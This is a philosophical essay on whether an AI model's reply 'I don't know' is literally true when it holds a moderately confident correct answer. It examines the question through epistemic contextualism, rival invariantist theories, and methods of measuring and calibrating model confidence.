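# Epistemic contextualism and the truth conditions of an AI's claim of ignorance

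## What a model says when it says "I don't know"

Epistemic contextualism is the view in the philosophy of language that what a sentence with "know" in it expresses, such as "Anna knows that the shop is open", depends partly on the conversation in which someone says it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes say that they don't know the answer to a question, which we will call a disclaimer. In some of these cases, the right answer can be recovered from the model's internal workings, with a fair degree of confidence attached. Whether the disclaimer is then literally true depends on what "know" requires.

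Suppose a user asks a model who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize in computational intelligence. The model gives the name Michio Sugeno a probability of 0.6, spreads the other 0.4 over several names, and replies "I don't know". The model is hypothetical, but the question is a sample item from an experiment on when models decline to answer, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The paper mistakenly gives the winner's first name as Michael. The awards booklet from IEEE (2010), the engineers' association that awards the prize, lists Michio Sugeno, for his work on the theory of fuzzy sets. A model could easily choose the wrong name. Kazuo Tanaka, one of the false options in the experiment, also works on fuzzy control, and the award went to John Hopfield in 2009 (IEEE, 2009) and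 Hans-Paul Schwefel in 2011 (IEEE, 2011). A probability of 0.6 is moderate confidence, because the model clearly favours one name but still has a large chance of being wrong.

### What the sentence denies

When a model is asked who received an award and replies "I don't know", the reply is short for "I don't know who received the award". The verb is followed by a question, not by a statement as in "I don't know that Michio Sugeno received the award", which would give the user the name. Philosophers call knowing who, where or whether "knowledge-wh". Brogaard's *What Mary Did Yesterday* states the standard reductionist analysis of it: someone knows who did a thing if some proposition answers the question and the person knows that proposition. On this analysis, the disclaimer means "there is no right answer to this question that I know". A model with no name in mind can truly say so, and so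 can a model with a name in mind, if the name is wrong or too weakly held to count as knowledge. Similarly, a model that says "I don't know" when asked whether Sugeno won is denying that it knows the correct answer, be it "yes" or "no".

Brogaard herself rejects the reductionist analysis, as do others. Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, treats a question as a way of dividing up the possibilities and makes knowledge-wh relative to that division. "Was it Sugeno or the Golden Gate?" and "Was it Sugeno or Tanaka?" have the same right answer, yet a model might be able to answer only one of them. An experimenter who turns an open question into a multiple-choice one may therefore make its answer easier to know. Phillips and George (2016) argue that false beliefs count as well. On one of the accounts they discuss, someone who knows one right answer but also believes a wrong one fails to know.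 Farkas, in *Know-wh does not reduce to know-that*, denies that knowledge-wh even requires knowing a proposition. But the award had a single recipient in 2010, and the reductionist analysis works well enough for a question with one right answer. Given that Sugeno won, the disclaimer is true if and only if the model does not know that he won.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) uses a simple formula in which a subject knows something if the subject has a true belief and is in a strong enough epistemic position. A disclaimer of knowledge can then be true because the subject lacks the belief, because the belief is false, or because the subject's epistemic position is too weak.

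- The favoured answer is wrong. If the model had put its 0.6 on Tanaka, the disclaimer would be true, and it would still be true at 0.99, because nobody knows a falsehood.
- The model does not believe the answer. A probability of 0.6 may be a lean that falls short of belief, or the answer may sit in the model's activations without guiding anything the model does.
- The model's position is too weak. It has the right answer and believes it, but its evidence is too thin, or the process behind the answer too unreliable, or its being right too much a matter of luck.

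Only the weakness of the model's epistemic position depends on the conversation's standard. Changing the conversation doesn't affect whether Tanaka won or whether the model believes it. In the running example, the name is right, so if 0.6 is also enough for belief, the truth of the disclaimer depends only on how strong a position "know" requires.

Contextualists hold that the speaker's context sets that demand. Their comparison is with sentences like "It is raining": a speaker in Lima and a speaker in Oslo use the same words about different places, so one can be right and the other wrong without any disagreement between them. In the same way, they argue, "I don't know" makes a different claim in a relaxed conversation and in an exacting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is firm that this is a thesis about the word and leaves open what knowledge itself is. Contextualists differ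 over what moves the standard, whether the practical stakes or the possibilities of error that people have in mind, while their opponents, the invariantists, deny that anything in the speaker's context moves it at all. Suppose for simplicity that the standard is a level of confidence, θ. At a pub quiz θ might be 0.5, and the model's disclaimer is false. For an engraver about to cut the winner's name into a plaque θ might be 0.95, and the same three words from the same model are true. (The numbers are only illustrative. Contextualists usually describe the standard in terms of evidence, reliability or the possibilities that a subject can rule out.)

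### Four measures of confidence

Comparing a model's confidence with θ requires expressing that confidence as a number. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for doing this and sorts them into three families: token probability, consistency across samples, and the model's own statement of its confidence. A fourth family probes the model's internal states.

As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over the tokens of an answer, so that long names do not score lower than short ones just because they have more tokens. The result depends on the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed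 the bare question, and 0.732 when they followed the prompt under which the models had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

A model gives a stated number when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. This is the easiest confidence figure to obtain and perhaps the least steady. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when allowed to. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only if confidence is below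 two thirds, so either the number or the pass doesn't reflect the model's confidence. These models have at most seven billion parameters, and much larger ones may be more consistent.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting how often each answer comes up. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) rejects this altogether as a measure of confidence, because it measures how often a model gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model that replies "3" to "1 + 1" in eight runs out of ten would get a confidence score of 0.8 for that answer.

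A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict something from a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The meaning of a probe's output depends on what the probe was trained to predict. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and they warn against reading its output as a sign that the model "knows it is right".

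The four measures can give quite different readings for one question. Here is an invented set for the Rosenblatt question:

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Confidence in "Michio Sugeno" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | reads the probability of the name's tokens after the bare question | 0.35 |
| Stated number | asks the model how likely its answer is to be right | 0.95 |
| Repeated sampling | asks ten times and gets "Michio Sugeno" six times | 0.60 |
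| Probe | applies a classifier, trained to predict correct answers, to the activations | 0.75 |

If θ is 0.7, the disclaimer is false if we measure confidence by the stated number or the probe, and true if we measure it by token probability or sampling, even though the conversation is the same. The figures in this example are invented, but a spread this wide is plausible. Kumaran and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between token and stated confidence in the four models they analysed. In the models Ghosh and colleagues tested, the raw stated and probe signals correlated at 0.086. A claim that a model "was 60% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method of measurement.

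### Calibration

Confidence also has to bear some relation to being right, and calibration is the name for that relation. In the definition that Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, give, a model is well calibrated if, for every level *p*, the answers it holds with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. A model that answers 100 questions as follows is perfectly calibrated:

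| Confidence | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. It is zero for this table. If the model had assigned 0.8 confidence to the forty answers in the middle row and still got 24 right, the error would be 0.08.

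Calibration describes a set of answers and can hide a good deal about the individual ones. The model in the table gets 59 questions right out of 100. A second model that assigned a confidence of 0.59 to each of the same 100 answers would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this. After adjustment, their models' stated confidence had a lower calibration error than repeated sampling did (0.037 against 0.070), but this was because it stayed near the average accuracy, and it separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well.

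Experimenters can also calibrate a model's confidence after the fact. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by dividing the scores behind its token probabilities by 4.1, a constant they had fitted on separate questions. If the other three options in a four-way question share the remainder equally, an adjusted confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a raw probability above 0.99. The raw output supports describing the model as nearly certain, while its track record supports describing it as 60% confident. The running example avoids this difficulty by stipulating that all four measures are 0.6 and that about 60% of the answers the model holds at that level are right.

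A model's calibration doesn't settle what it should say. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that gives fifty answers at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, but words every one as a flat "The answer is X". A calibrated model could just as well reply "I don't know" to all fifty questions.

### Whether a model can know anything at all

The discussion so far has assumed that a model can believe, know and assert things, which many people deny. The assumption relies on functional definitions. A model believes an answer if some state in it leads it to use that answer across a range of tasks. It knows the answer if the belief is true and its epistemic position is strong enough. It asserts something when it produces a declarative sentence in a setting where users treat such sentences as information. None of this requires consciousness, and each part has precedent. *From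 Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's belief as a quantity that ought to rise and fall with the evidence, and tests whether it does. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers "quasi-assertion" as a fallback term for speech without full-blooded belief or intention, and suggests that the missing attitudes may make no difference to how a hearer learns from what is said. Even *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which denies that these systems have unified beliefs, allows the word "belief" where a writer carefully specifies the functional role.

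Other researchers would reject the assumption. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to credit models only with "instrumental knowledge", or statistical connections that support useful predictions. It also reports a blunter reply from other cognitive scientists that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. If that reply is right, a model's "I don't know" is always true, whether it answers the Rosenblatt question or "What is two plus two?". Contextualism does not avoid this result, because the objection is that the model has no beliefs, and lowering θ does not give it any.

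A reader who takes that view still has to answer most of the question. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as knowledge claims, by asking whether the force of a sentence matches the evidence available to the system. The same approach works for disclaimers if the reader replaces "the model knows who won" with "the model has a correct answer that is reliable enough for this conversation". The reader must then say how reliable is enough, and whether that differs between the pub quiz and the plaque. Such a reader gives up the claim that the English word "know" fixes the answer, and evidence about how people use the word then bears on what a user will take the disclaimer to mean.

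## How contextualists say the standard for "know" moves

For contextualists, the model's "I don't know" makes one claim at the pub quiz and a different claim in front of the engraver. Each claim keeps its truth value wherever anyone considers it, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against saying that a single claim is false at the quiz and becomes true at the engraver's. Ichikawa, in *What is Epistemic Contextualism?*, illustrates this with a toy theory that has only two kinds of knowledge, a low-standards kind that is easy to get and a high-standards kind that is rare. The conversation determines which kind "know" refers to. At the quiz, "I don't know" means that the model lacks low-standards knowledge of who won, which is false. At the engraver's, it means that the model lacks high-standards knowledge, which is true and was already true during the quiz, although nobody there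 had said it.

So the model loses no knowledge when the conversation turns serious. According to Ichikawa, saying that people stop knowing things when the context changes confuses using a word with talking about it, like saying that one person becomes another when somebody else says "I". Contextualists allow many standards, so we can treat θ as a variable level.

### The airport case

The everyday evidence for contextualism comes from pairs of conversations, and one of the best-known pairs is from the philosopher Stewart Cohen. Mary and John are at the airport in Los Angeles, considering a flight to New York. They need to know whether it stops in Chicago, where they have to meet an important business contact. They overhear a passenger, Smith, say he knows it does because his itinerary lists the stop. Mary objects that the itinerary could contain a misprint or the airline could have changed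 the schedule. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline's agent.

Cohen argues that if Smith is wrong to claim knowledge, then so is nearly everyone who claims to know something from a timetable or a diary, and we lack most of the knowledge we ordinarily claim. If Mary and John are wrong to deny that Smith knows, they should be able to say that he knows about the stop but that they still need to check, which Cohen finds hard to make sense of. He concludes that both parties speak truly, by different standards.

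The argument depends on the judgement that both parties sound right, and experimenters have disputed whether ordinary speakers share it. Smith also has rather good evidence, since a printed itinerary is presumably right far more than 60% of the time. The case therefore shows at most that the standard moves, and does not show that it ever drops as low as 0.6.

Mary and John are also talking about somebody else, whereas a disclaimer is about the speaker, as are the claims in Keith DeRose's bank case. Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday and says she knows it will be open the next day, because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, she has a bill to pay, her wife Sarah reminds her that banks change their hours, and Hannah says she doesn't know after all. Blome-Tillmann (2014), in *Knowledge and Presuppositions*, reports the intuition that she speaks truly both times,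 though her evidence is the same.

### Four accounts of what moves the standard

Both cases change how much depends on the answer and, at the same time, which errors somebody has mentioned. Contextualists disagree about how these changes move the standard and about what it measures. As *S knows that p* (2014) explains, Cohen and David Lewis think it measures evidence, while DeRose thinks it measures how reliably a belief tracks the truth.

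DeRose's Rule of Sensitivity uses an idea from Robert Nozick. A belief is sensitive if the subject would not have formed it, by the same method, had it been false. When someone says that a subject knows or doesn't know something, the standard tends to rise until only a sensitive belief counts as knowledge. In the Rosenblatt question, whether the model's belief is sensitive depends on which name it would have favoured if Sugeno had lost. Suppose its 0.6 comes from a faint trace of the awards list in its training data. If Tanaka had won, the list would have named him and the model would probably have favoured him, so the belief is sensitive. But if the 0.6 comes from a general association between Sugeno and fuzzy systems, the model would have favoured Sugeno whoever had won, so the belief is not sensitive.

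In that second situation, uttering the disclaimer tends to make it true. DeRose says the same of the sceptic, who introduces a very high standard just by saying "I don't know that I'm not a brain in a vat". It is a little unclear whether the rule covers disclaimers, since they name no answer. One model's disclaimer can therefore be true and another's false even if both models assign 0.6 to "Sugeno".

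Cohen starts from justification, which comes in degrees. His rule of salience requires reasons good enough to rule out the errors that stand out in the conversation. If the user says "I thought it was Tanaka", the model needs some reason to prefer Sugeno to Tanaka in particular. A model with the IEEE booklet in its prompt has an excellent reason. A model answering from memory less obviously has reasons of the kind Cohen means, since it may have only a tendency to favour one name.

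*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis 1996) gives the most detailed account. A subject knows something if the subject's evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we" are properly ignoring. Evidence means perceptual experience and memory, and it eliminates a possibility if the subject's experience or memory would have been different in it. If all of a model's parameters count as memory, the evidence eliminates too much. Had Tanaka won, some web pages would have been different, and so some parameters would have differed in a distant decimal place, whether or not the model could use the difference. It is more sensible to count only what the model can use to answer the question, which is a lean of 0.6 towards Sugeno and, say, 0.2 towards Tanaka. That lean is compatible with Tanaka's having won.

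Lewis gives a list of rules for when a possibility can be properly ignored. His Rule of Reliability lets people assume, until something suggests otherwise, that memory is working. But his Rule of Belief forbids ignoring a possibility to which the subject gives, or ought to give, a sufficiently high degree of belief. How high that is may depend on the stakes, and he gives no figure, but it is hard to see the rival name's 0.2 as negligible even at a quiz. So on his account the disclaimer is true at the quiz as well as at the engraver's, even before anyone has mentioned a rival name. This result is stricter than the one the simple picture gives with θ at 0.5. The obstacle to knowledge is the specific rival with a fifth of the probability, not lack of confidence itself, since Lewis allows that a timid student can know an answer that he has no confidence in.

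Another rule, the Rule of Attention, makes knowledge even easier to lose. If the people talking are attending to a possibility, however far-fetched, they are not ignoring it, and so they cannot be properly ignoring it.

Blome-Tillmann, in *Presuppositional Epistemic Contextualism and the Problem of Known Presuppositions*, keeps most of this theory but replaces the Rule of Attention with a Rule of Presupposition. Under the new rule, a possibility matters if it is compatible with what the speakers presuppose, meaning what they are disposed to treat as common ground in their use of language. Because this definition concerns behaviour, we can apply it to a model without deciding anything about its inner life. When a user asks who won, neither party yet presupposes that Tanaka lost, so the model has to rule him out unless both presuppose that its memory for such things is sound. Even then, the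 Rule of Belief applies, because the Rule of Presupposition can only add to the possibilities that matter. At 0.6 against 0.2, Blome-Tillmann and Lewis should agree that the disclaimer is true.

We need a more confident model to show how the four accounts differ. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.97 to Sugeno and 0.01 to Tanaka, but still says "I don't know". Suppose also that its belief is sensitive and the user trusts its memory, so the disclaimer is at first false on all four accounts. The user then says, "My cousin says it was Tanaka, but he says that about every prize", and the model repeats its disclaimer.

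| Account | What decides the matter | The repeated disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| DeRose's rule | whether the model would have favoured Sugeno even if he had lost | false, because the belief is sensitive |
| Cohen's rule | whether Tanaka now stands out as a possible winner | true if he does and the model's reasons don't exclude him |
| Lewis's rule | whether anyone is attending to the possibility | true, unless the model's evidence eliminates it |
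| Blome-Tillmann's rule | whether the speakers take the possibility seriously | false, as long as both treat the remark as a joke |

The Rule of Attention gives the user too much power, because she could make almost any model's disclaimer true by reading names aloud from a telephone directory. Lewis's partial remedy is that people can tacitly agree to talk as if nobody had mentioned the possibility, and after a while they really will be ignoring it. But it is simpler to deny that a joke changes the standard at all. Montminy and Skolits (2014), in *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism*, go further and say that even taking a possible error seriously doesn't automatically raise the standard.

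### Whose context sets the standard for a model

Contextualists usually say that the purposes, expectations and presuppositions of the people talking set the standard for "know". When the speaker is a model, these could come from several sources.

The model's own purposes, if it has any, are a poor choice for setting the standard. A model that aimed above all never to be wrong would set θ close to 1 and could then truthfully say "I don't know" about almost anything. Standing instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the model, might have the same effect. An example is "say you don't know unless you are certain". Such instructions may well explain why the model produces a disclaimer, but users don't normally see them and so cannot work out that "know" means "know for certain". We would not let a company's staff manual fix what a shop assistant's "I don't know" means to a customer.

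The user's stakes look more promising, since stakes raise the standard in the airport and bank cases. But a model often has no information about them. A quiz player and an engraver can type the same question and receive the same reply. If their private stakes set the standard, the reply is false when given to one of them and true when given to the other, and nothing in either conversation shows which user received the false one.

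The remaining option is a standard that the participants share. DeRose compares a conversation to a game with a single scoreboard. Speakers can push the standard up or down, but at any moment the same standard applies to all of them, so "you know" and "you don't know" conflict. Lewis's "we" also covers both speaker and hearers, and Cohen, in *Knowledge, Context, and Social Standards*, describes the standards as typically social. A shared standard suits a model fairly well, because it requires only that the model and the user respond to each other's moves. McKenna (2015), in *Epistemic Contextualism Defended*, lists some of the moves open to a speaker who has claimed knowledge when someone else raises a possible error. She can take the error seriously, try to get everyone to ignore it, or spell out the standard she had in mind, all of which a model can do in text.

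Sometimes the two sides never agree on a standard. DeRose holds that a subject who falls between the competing standards is in a gap, where neither side speaks truly. If the user's standard is 0.5 and the model's is 0.95, a model at 0.6 is in the gap, and its disclaimer is neither true nor false. At 0.3 it would fail both standards, and the disclaimer would be true.

The quiz player and the engraver might both receive the same reply, "I don't know". If they are in separate chats, the reply can make two different claims. If they are in a group chat, there is one scoreboard. If the engraver explains about the plaque and the quiz player accepts the higher standard, that standard holds for both of them and the disclaimer is true. If the quiz player insists that it's only a quiz, the disclaimer may fall in the gap. If neither says what the answer is for, the normal standard for a factual question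 to a chatbot presumably applies, and both receive the same claim with the same truth value. The engraver's private stakes then give her a reason to check the name, but they don't change the claim she received.

### "So you did know"

Suppose the model says "I don't know", the user asks for its best guess, and it answers "Sugeno". The user looks it up and replies, "So you did know". She evidently thinks the model's first answer was false.

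The guess does not contradict the disclaimer. Montminy and Skolits class guesses and conjectures as "weak assertives", which aim at truth but require only some evidence, whereas DeRose ties full assertion to knowledge by the standard in play. The user's last remark is harder to assess. "Did know" refers to the model's position at the time of the disclaimer, but on a contextualist view the current conversation sets the standard for the remark. If θ has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5 since the disclaimer, the disclaimer and the remark are both true, and only the word "so" is a mistake. If θ has not changed, one of them is false.

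A contextualist who wants to count both claims as true has to find something that lowered the standard. The request for a guess probably didn't lower it, because people tend to ask for guesses when they accept that they won't get knowledge. Lewis also thinks that standards rise more easily than they fall. To lower them, people have to start ignoring possibilities they have just been attending to, and he doubts they can do this at will, though they can pretend to.

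Palle Yourgrau challenged contextualists with a dialogue in which the standard rises. A man says that an animal is a zebra. His companion asks whether he can rule out a cleverly painted mule, and he can't. When his companion presses him to admit that he didn't know it was a zebra, he answers that he did know before the question but no longer does. DeRose replies that contextualists need not allow this answer. Once the mule is under discussion, the higher standard applies to "did know" as well as "know", so the man should admit that he didn't know. He may add that the sentence "I know it's a zebra" would have been true if he had said it earlier, but that it now makes a more demanding claim, which is false.

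By the same reasoning, if the standard has fallen, the model should concede that it did know. It may add that its earlier sentence was true by the standard that applied then, though this would sound like an excuse. Nikola Kompa calls a similar remark about the zebra "an unpleasant consequence" of contextualism.

Judgements about similar cases tend to support the model rather than the user. Blome-Tillmann imagines that Peter plays Russian roulette with one bullet and seven empty chambers, and survives. Peter says afterwards, "I didn't know that the chamber would be empty", and this is plainly true. The probability of an empty chamber was 0.875, well above the model's 0.6, and finding the chamber empty does not mean that Peter knew beforehand that it would be. The analogy is imperfect because Peter had only the odds, while the model's lean may come from a record of the award.

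Another of Blome-Tillmann's examples involves no random draw. Hannah has safely deposited her money, and at a party on Saturday evening she tells friends that she hadn't known the bank would be open. Her claim also sounds true, although nothing is at stake any longer. This example is a problem for his own theory. Everyone at the party presupposes that the bank was open, so the Rule of Presupposition does not make the possibility that it was closed relevant, and he has to add another rule to get the right result.

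The user may instead mean that the answer was in the model all along. Lewis leaves some room for this. He describes two philosophers on a walk who talk themselves out of everything they know, while the part of each mind that is finding the way still knows where they are. He suggests that a divided subject knows something if any one of its compartments does. A model would then have known the answer if its guessing compartment held "Sugeno" firmly enough, whatever evidence the part that wrote the disclaimer had. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* objects that this conflicts with Lewis's central claim that attending to possible errors destroys knowledge. Lewis's suggestion would not help the user in the running example anyway, because the guess there still rests on the same 0.6.

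### Semantic blindness

If the disclaimer and "So you did know" are both true, the user misunderstands how her own words relate to the model's. Stephen Schiffer does not believe that speakers make this kind of error. If the content of "know" changed with the conversation, he argues, we would know what we were saying and would not get "bamboozled by our own words". John Hawthorne calls the alleged condition "semantic blindness".

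DeRose replies that every theory has to accept that many speakers are wrong about their own language. If a group of people are asked whether the sceptic's conclusion contradicts an ordinary claim to know, some will say yes and others no, so many of them will be wrong whichever theory is correct. Cohen gives the example of "flat". A competent speaker who is shown smaller and smaller bumps can come to doubt that anything is flat. She may think that this conflicts with what she says about flat surfaces every day, but it doesn't, because the standard for "flat" has changed.

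The comparison with "flat" is imperfect. Two people who disagree about whether Kansas is flat will stop once they see that one means "without mountains" and the other "without hills". When philosophers offer the same explanation for "know", many people don't accept it. *Contextualism, Skepticism, and Invariantism* (2010) observes that people who challenge everyday claims from a high standard typically mean that the claimants don't know what they claim to know. Cohen answers that context-sensitivity is harder to notice in some words than in others. But it can't be too hard to notice in "know", since the contextualist's evidence is that speakers adjust their use of the word to the conversation. Cohen's answer therefore requires that speakers respond to the standard while they talk but fail to recognize it when someone points it out.

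The objection seems less damaging for disclaimers than for scepticism. If the model explains, "I had a name in mind, but I wasn't sure enough of it for a plaque", the user will probably let the matter drop. Hawthorne thinks we have very few ways of clarifying "know" like this. McKenna disagrees, and gives the example of a man who says he knows the bank is open and, when challenged, replies that he meant "by any reasonable standard" and not with absolute certainty. The model's explanation is weaker evidence for contextualism than it looks, because an invariantist can take it as the model's reason for not volunteering the name, with no bearing on what "know" meant.

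### "Know" and "tall"

Jason Stanley raises a grammatical objection. Contextualists often compare "know" with "tall" and "flat", which apply above a cut-off on a scale that the conversation sets. These adjectives take degrees, so a person can be very tall or taller than someone else, but we don't say that someone "very knows" who won an award. If θ were a movable cut-off on a scale of confidence, we might expect "know" to behave more like the adjectives.

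McKenna adopts Blome-Tillmann's reply, which uses "snore" to argue that a verb can depend on a scale without taking degrees itself. A student in a library can truly complain that a sleeping man is snoring, while the man's partner, hearing the same noise in bed, could truly say that he is only asleep. The cut-off for "snore" moves along a scale of loudness, yet we don't say that someone "very snores". We say that he snores loudly, or more loudly than someone else. Similarly, we say that people know things with certainty, or on better evidence than someone else has. Peter Ludlow adds examples from Google searches in which "know" appears with phrases like "by objective standards". Stanley is unimpressed by this kind of evidence because people also say that France is hexagonal by loose standards, which shows nothing about the word "hexagonal".

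The snoring example answers the grammatical objection, but it doesn't show that the cut-off for "know" moves. As Richard Feldman points out, justification can come in degrees while knowledge requires the same degree of it in every conversation. The case for a moving θ therefore rests on pairs like the airport and the bank, and on whether anyone can explain them with a fixed θ.

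## What rival theories say about the same disclaimer

### One standard for every conversation

Classical invariantists keep θ fixed. MacFarlane (2004), in *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions*, compares their standard to the distance in "six feet apart", which is the same whoever is talking. The model's disclaimer is therefore false both at the quiz and in front of the engraver if 0.6 meets the standard, and true in both places if it doesn't. Moderate invariantists set the standard at a level people can ordinarily meet, while sceptical invariantists set it so high that people seldom or never meet it. For a sceptical invariantist, the model's disclaimer is true, but the same words would also be true if the chair of the committee that gave Sugeno the award said them.

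A good argument for a fixed standard comes from how people pass on knowledge claims. Suppose the quiz player tells the engraver, "The chatbot knows who won." The engraver will probably remember this and repeat it without asking what standard the quiz player had in mind. If the standard varied, what she repeats could be false even though what she heard was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this worry about memory and testimony to Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne.

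Invariantists still have to explain why it sounds right to deny knowledge when the stakes rise. Patrick Rysiew and Jessica Brown appeal to what a sentence conveys beyond its literal meaning. When Mary and John deny that the passenger at the airport knows about the stop, they convey that they still need to check because his evidence is not good enough. That is true, so they mistakenly think the denial itself is true. Similarly, when the model says "I don't know", it conveys that the engraver should not rely on its word when cutting a name, which is sound advice even if the sentence is false.

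MacFarlane objects that the risk of misleading people is a reason not to say something true, but it is not a reason to assert the opposite. Before a team's first game, it would be true but misleading to say that the team has won all its games so far, yet nobody would therefore say that it hasn't. By the same reasoning, a model that might mislead the engraver by saying "I know" should say "Probably Sugeno, but check". Rysiew's side can answer that denying knowledge also conveys something useful. But the hedged answer is true, conveys the same warning, and gives her a name to check.

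*Pragmatic Contextualism* (Pynn 2015) offers a compromise that separates what a sentence literally means from what a speaker asserts with it. When a mother tells a child with a nasty scrape "You're not going to die", the sentence literally means that he will never die, but she asserts only that the scrape won't kill him. Pynn thinks that "know" has one fairly undemanding meaning, and that speakers in exacting conversations use it to assert something about a more demanding kind of knowledge. If 0.6 satisfies the undemanding meaning, the sentence that the engraver reads is false, but the model's assertion is true. Whether the disclaimer is literally true then depends on whether we are asking about the sentence or the assertion.

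Kent Bach and Jennifer Nagel offer psychological explanations. Bach says that in the airport case, Mary is no longer sure the plane stops in Chicago, so she can't consistently say that anyone knows it does. Nagel points out that we expect people with a lot at stake to gather more evidence before they make up their minds. If they haven't, we assume that they lack a settled belief or formed one in haste. We also tend to project our own doubts onto others. In *Feeling of Certainty and the Shiftiness of Knowledge Utterances*, Spatan and Semenescu (2024) report that people's willingness to ascribe knowledge correlates highly with their own confidence in the claim.

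These explanations fit the engraver's reaction quite well, because she may be projecting her own doubts onto the model. They may also apply to the model itself. Its token confidence depends on the text preceding the answer, so the word "plaque" in a prompt might lower its confidence from 0.6 to, say, 0.3. The model might then no longer believe that Sugeno won, in which case any invariantist would accept the disclaimer as true. An experimenter who varies the stakes in a prompt therefore needs to remeasure the model's confidence for each version. The running example rules out this explanation by stipulating that the confidence stays at 0.6.

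Mikkel Gerken's explanation is that people who are thinking about a possible error tend to treat it as relevant to whether somebody knows, even when it isn't. This works best for remote errors, such as a misprint in the IEEE booklet. It works less well when the model gives Tanaka a probability of 0.2, because taking Tanaka seriously is then hardly a bias, and if anyone's attention is at fault, it is the quiz player's for overlooking him.

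The biggest difficulty for moderate invariantists is the link between knowledge and action. MacFarlane notes that ordinary speakers accept that we should assert only what we know and should base our decisions on it. Yet if the model knows that Sugeno won, it is hard to see why it shouldn't tell the engraver so, and why she shouldn't start cutting. A moderate invariantist has to either call her caution unwarranted or accept a weaker link between knowledge and action.

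### When the subject's own stakes count

Subject-sensitive invariantists deny that the speaker's context changes the standard for "know", but hold that a subject with more at stake needs a stronger epistemic position in order to know. Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend versions of this view. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, base theirs on the principle that a subject knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true, that is, to do whatever would be rational on the assumption that it is true.

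Suppose a driver knows, from an ordinary memory of parking, that her car is legally parked. The police then start ticketing cars on her quiet street for the first time. Her memory is as good as before, but it may no longer be rational for her to leave the car unchecked. By the principle, she no longer knows that it is legally parked. We could avoid this result by saying that knowledge always requires the strongest possible position, but then the driver never knew, and most of us don't know most of what we think we know.

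Fantl and McGrath support the principle by pointing to how people defend their actions. A man who drives home on the night before Thanksgiving without stopping for yams tells his wife, "I know we have them at home." This would be a poor defence if knowing did not make it rational to drive straight home. A review of their book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two travellers who overhear that a train is the express. Taking the slow train would be a small nuisance for Matt, but it would make Jeremy miss a payment to his bookmaker and lose a finger. Although they have the same evidence, Matt seems to know that the train is the express, while Jeremy seems not to know until he checks.

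Fantl and McGrath allow us to read "rational" as "having the highest expected value", so we can apply the principle to the Rosenblatt question. Suppose a right name is worth 1, a wrong name −*c*, and silence 0. If we assume that Sugeno won, the best act is to name him. But at a confidence of 0.6, naming him has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4*c*, which is higher than that of silence only if *c* is below 1.5.

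- At a quiz where wrong answers cost nothing, naming him is worth 0.6. The model passes the test, so the principle gives no reason to deny that it knows.
- In an examination that deducts two marks for a wrong answer, naming him is worth −0.2. The model should stay silent, so it does not know and the disclaimer is true.
- For the engraver, a ruined plaque might cost 19. Naming Sugeno is then worth −7, and the disclaimer is true again.

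Passing the test is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. At the quiz, a model that gave Sugeno a probability of only 0.05 would also pass, provided no other name had a higher probability.

The principle has a strange consequence for models that can search the web. Suppose that searching always finds the right name but lowers the score by 0.1. At the quiz, an immediate answer is worth 0.6 and a search is worth 0.9, so the model should search. But on the assumption that Sugeno won, it should answer immediately. It is therefore not rational for the model to act as if he won, so it doesn't know that he did, just because it has a search tool it hasn't used. A defender might accept this, because someone who ought to look something up arguably doesn't know it yet. But if searching lowers the score by only 0.001, the same reasoning applies at a confidence of 0.99, and models that can search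 this easily would know very little until they had searched.

All these figures depend on counting the losses from an error as the model's. When a person says "I don't know", the speaker is also the subject, and MacFarlane points out that this makes contextualism and subject-sensitive invariantism hard to tell apart. The two theories are easier to distinguish when a model says it, because the engraver, rather than the model, pays for the ruined plaque.

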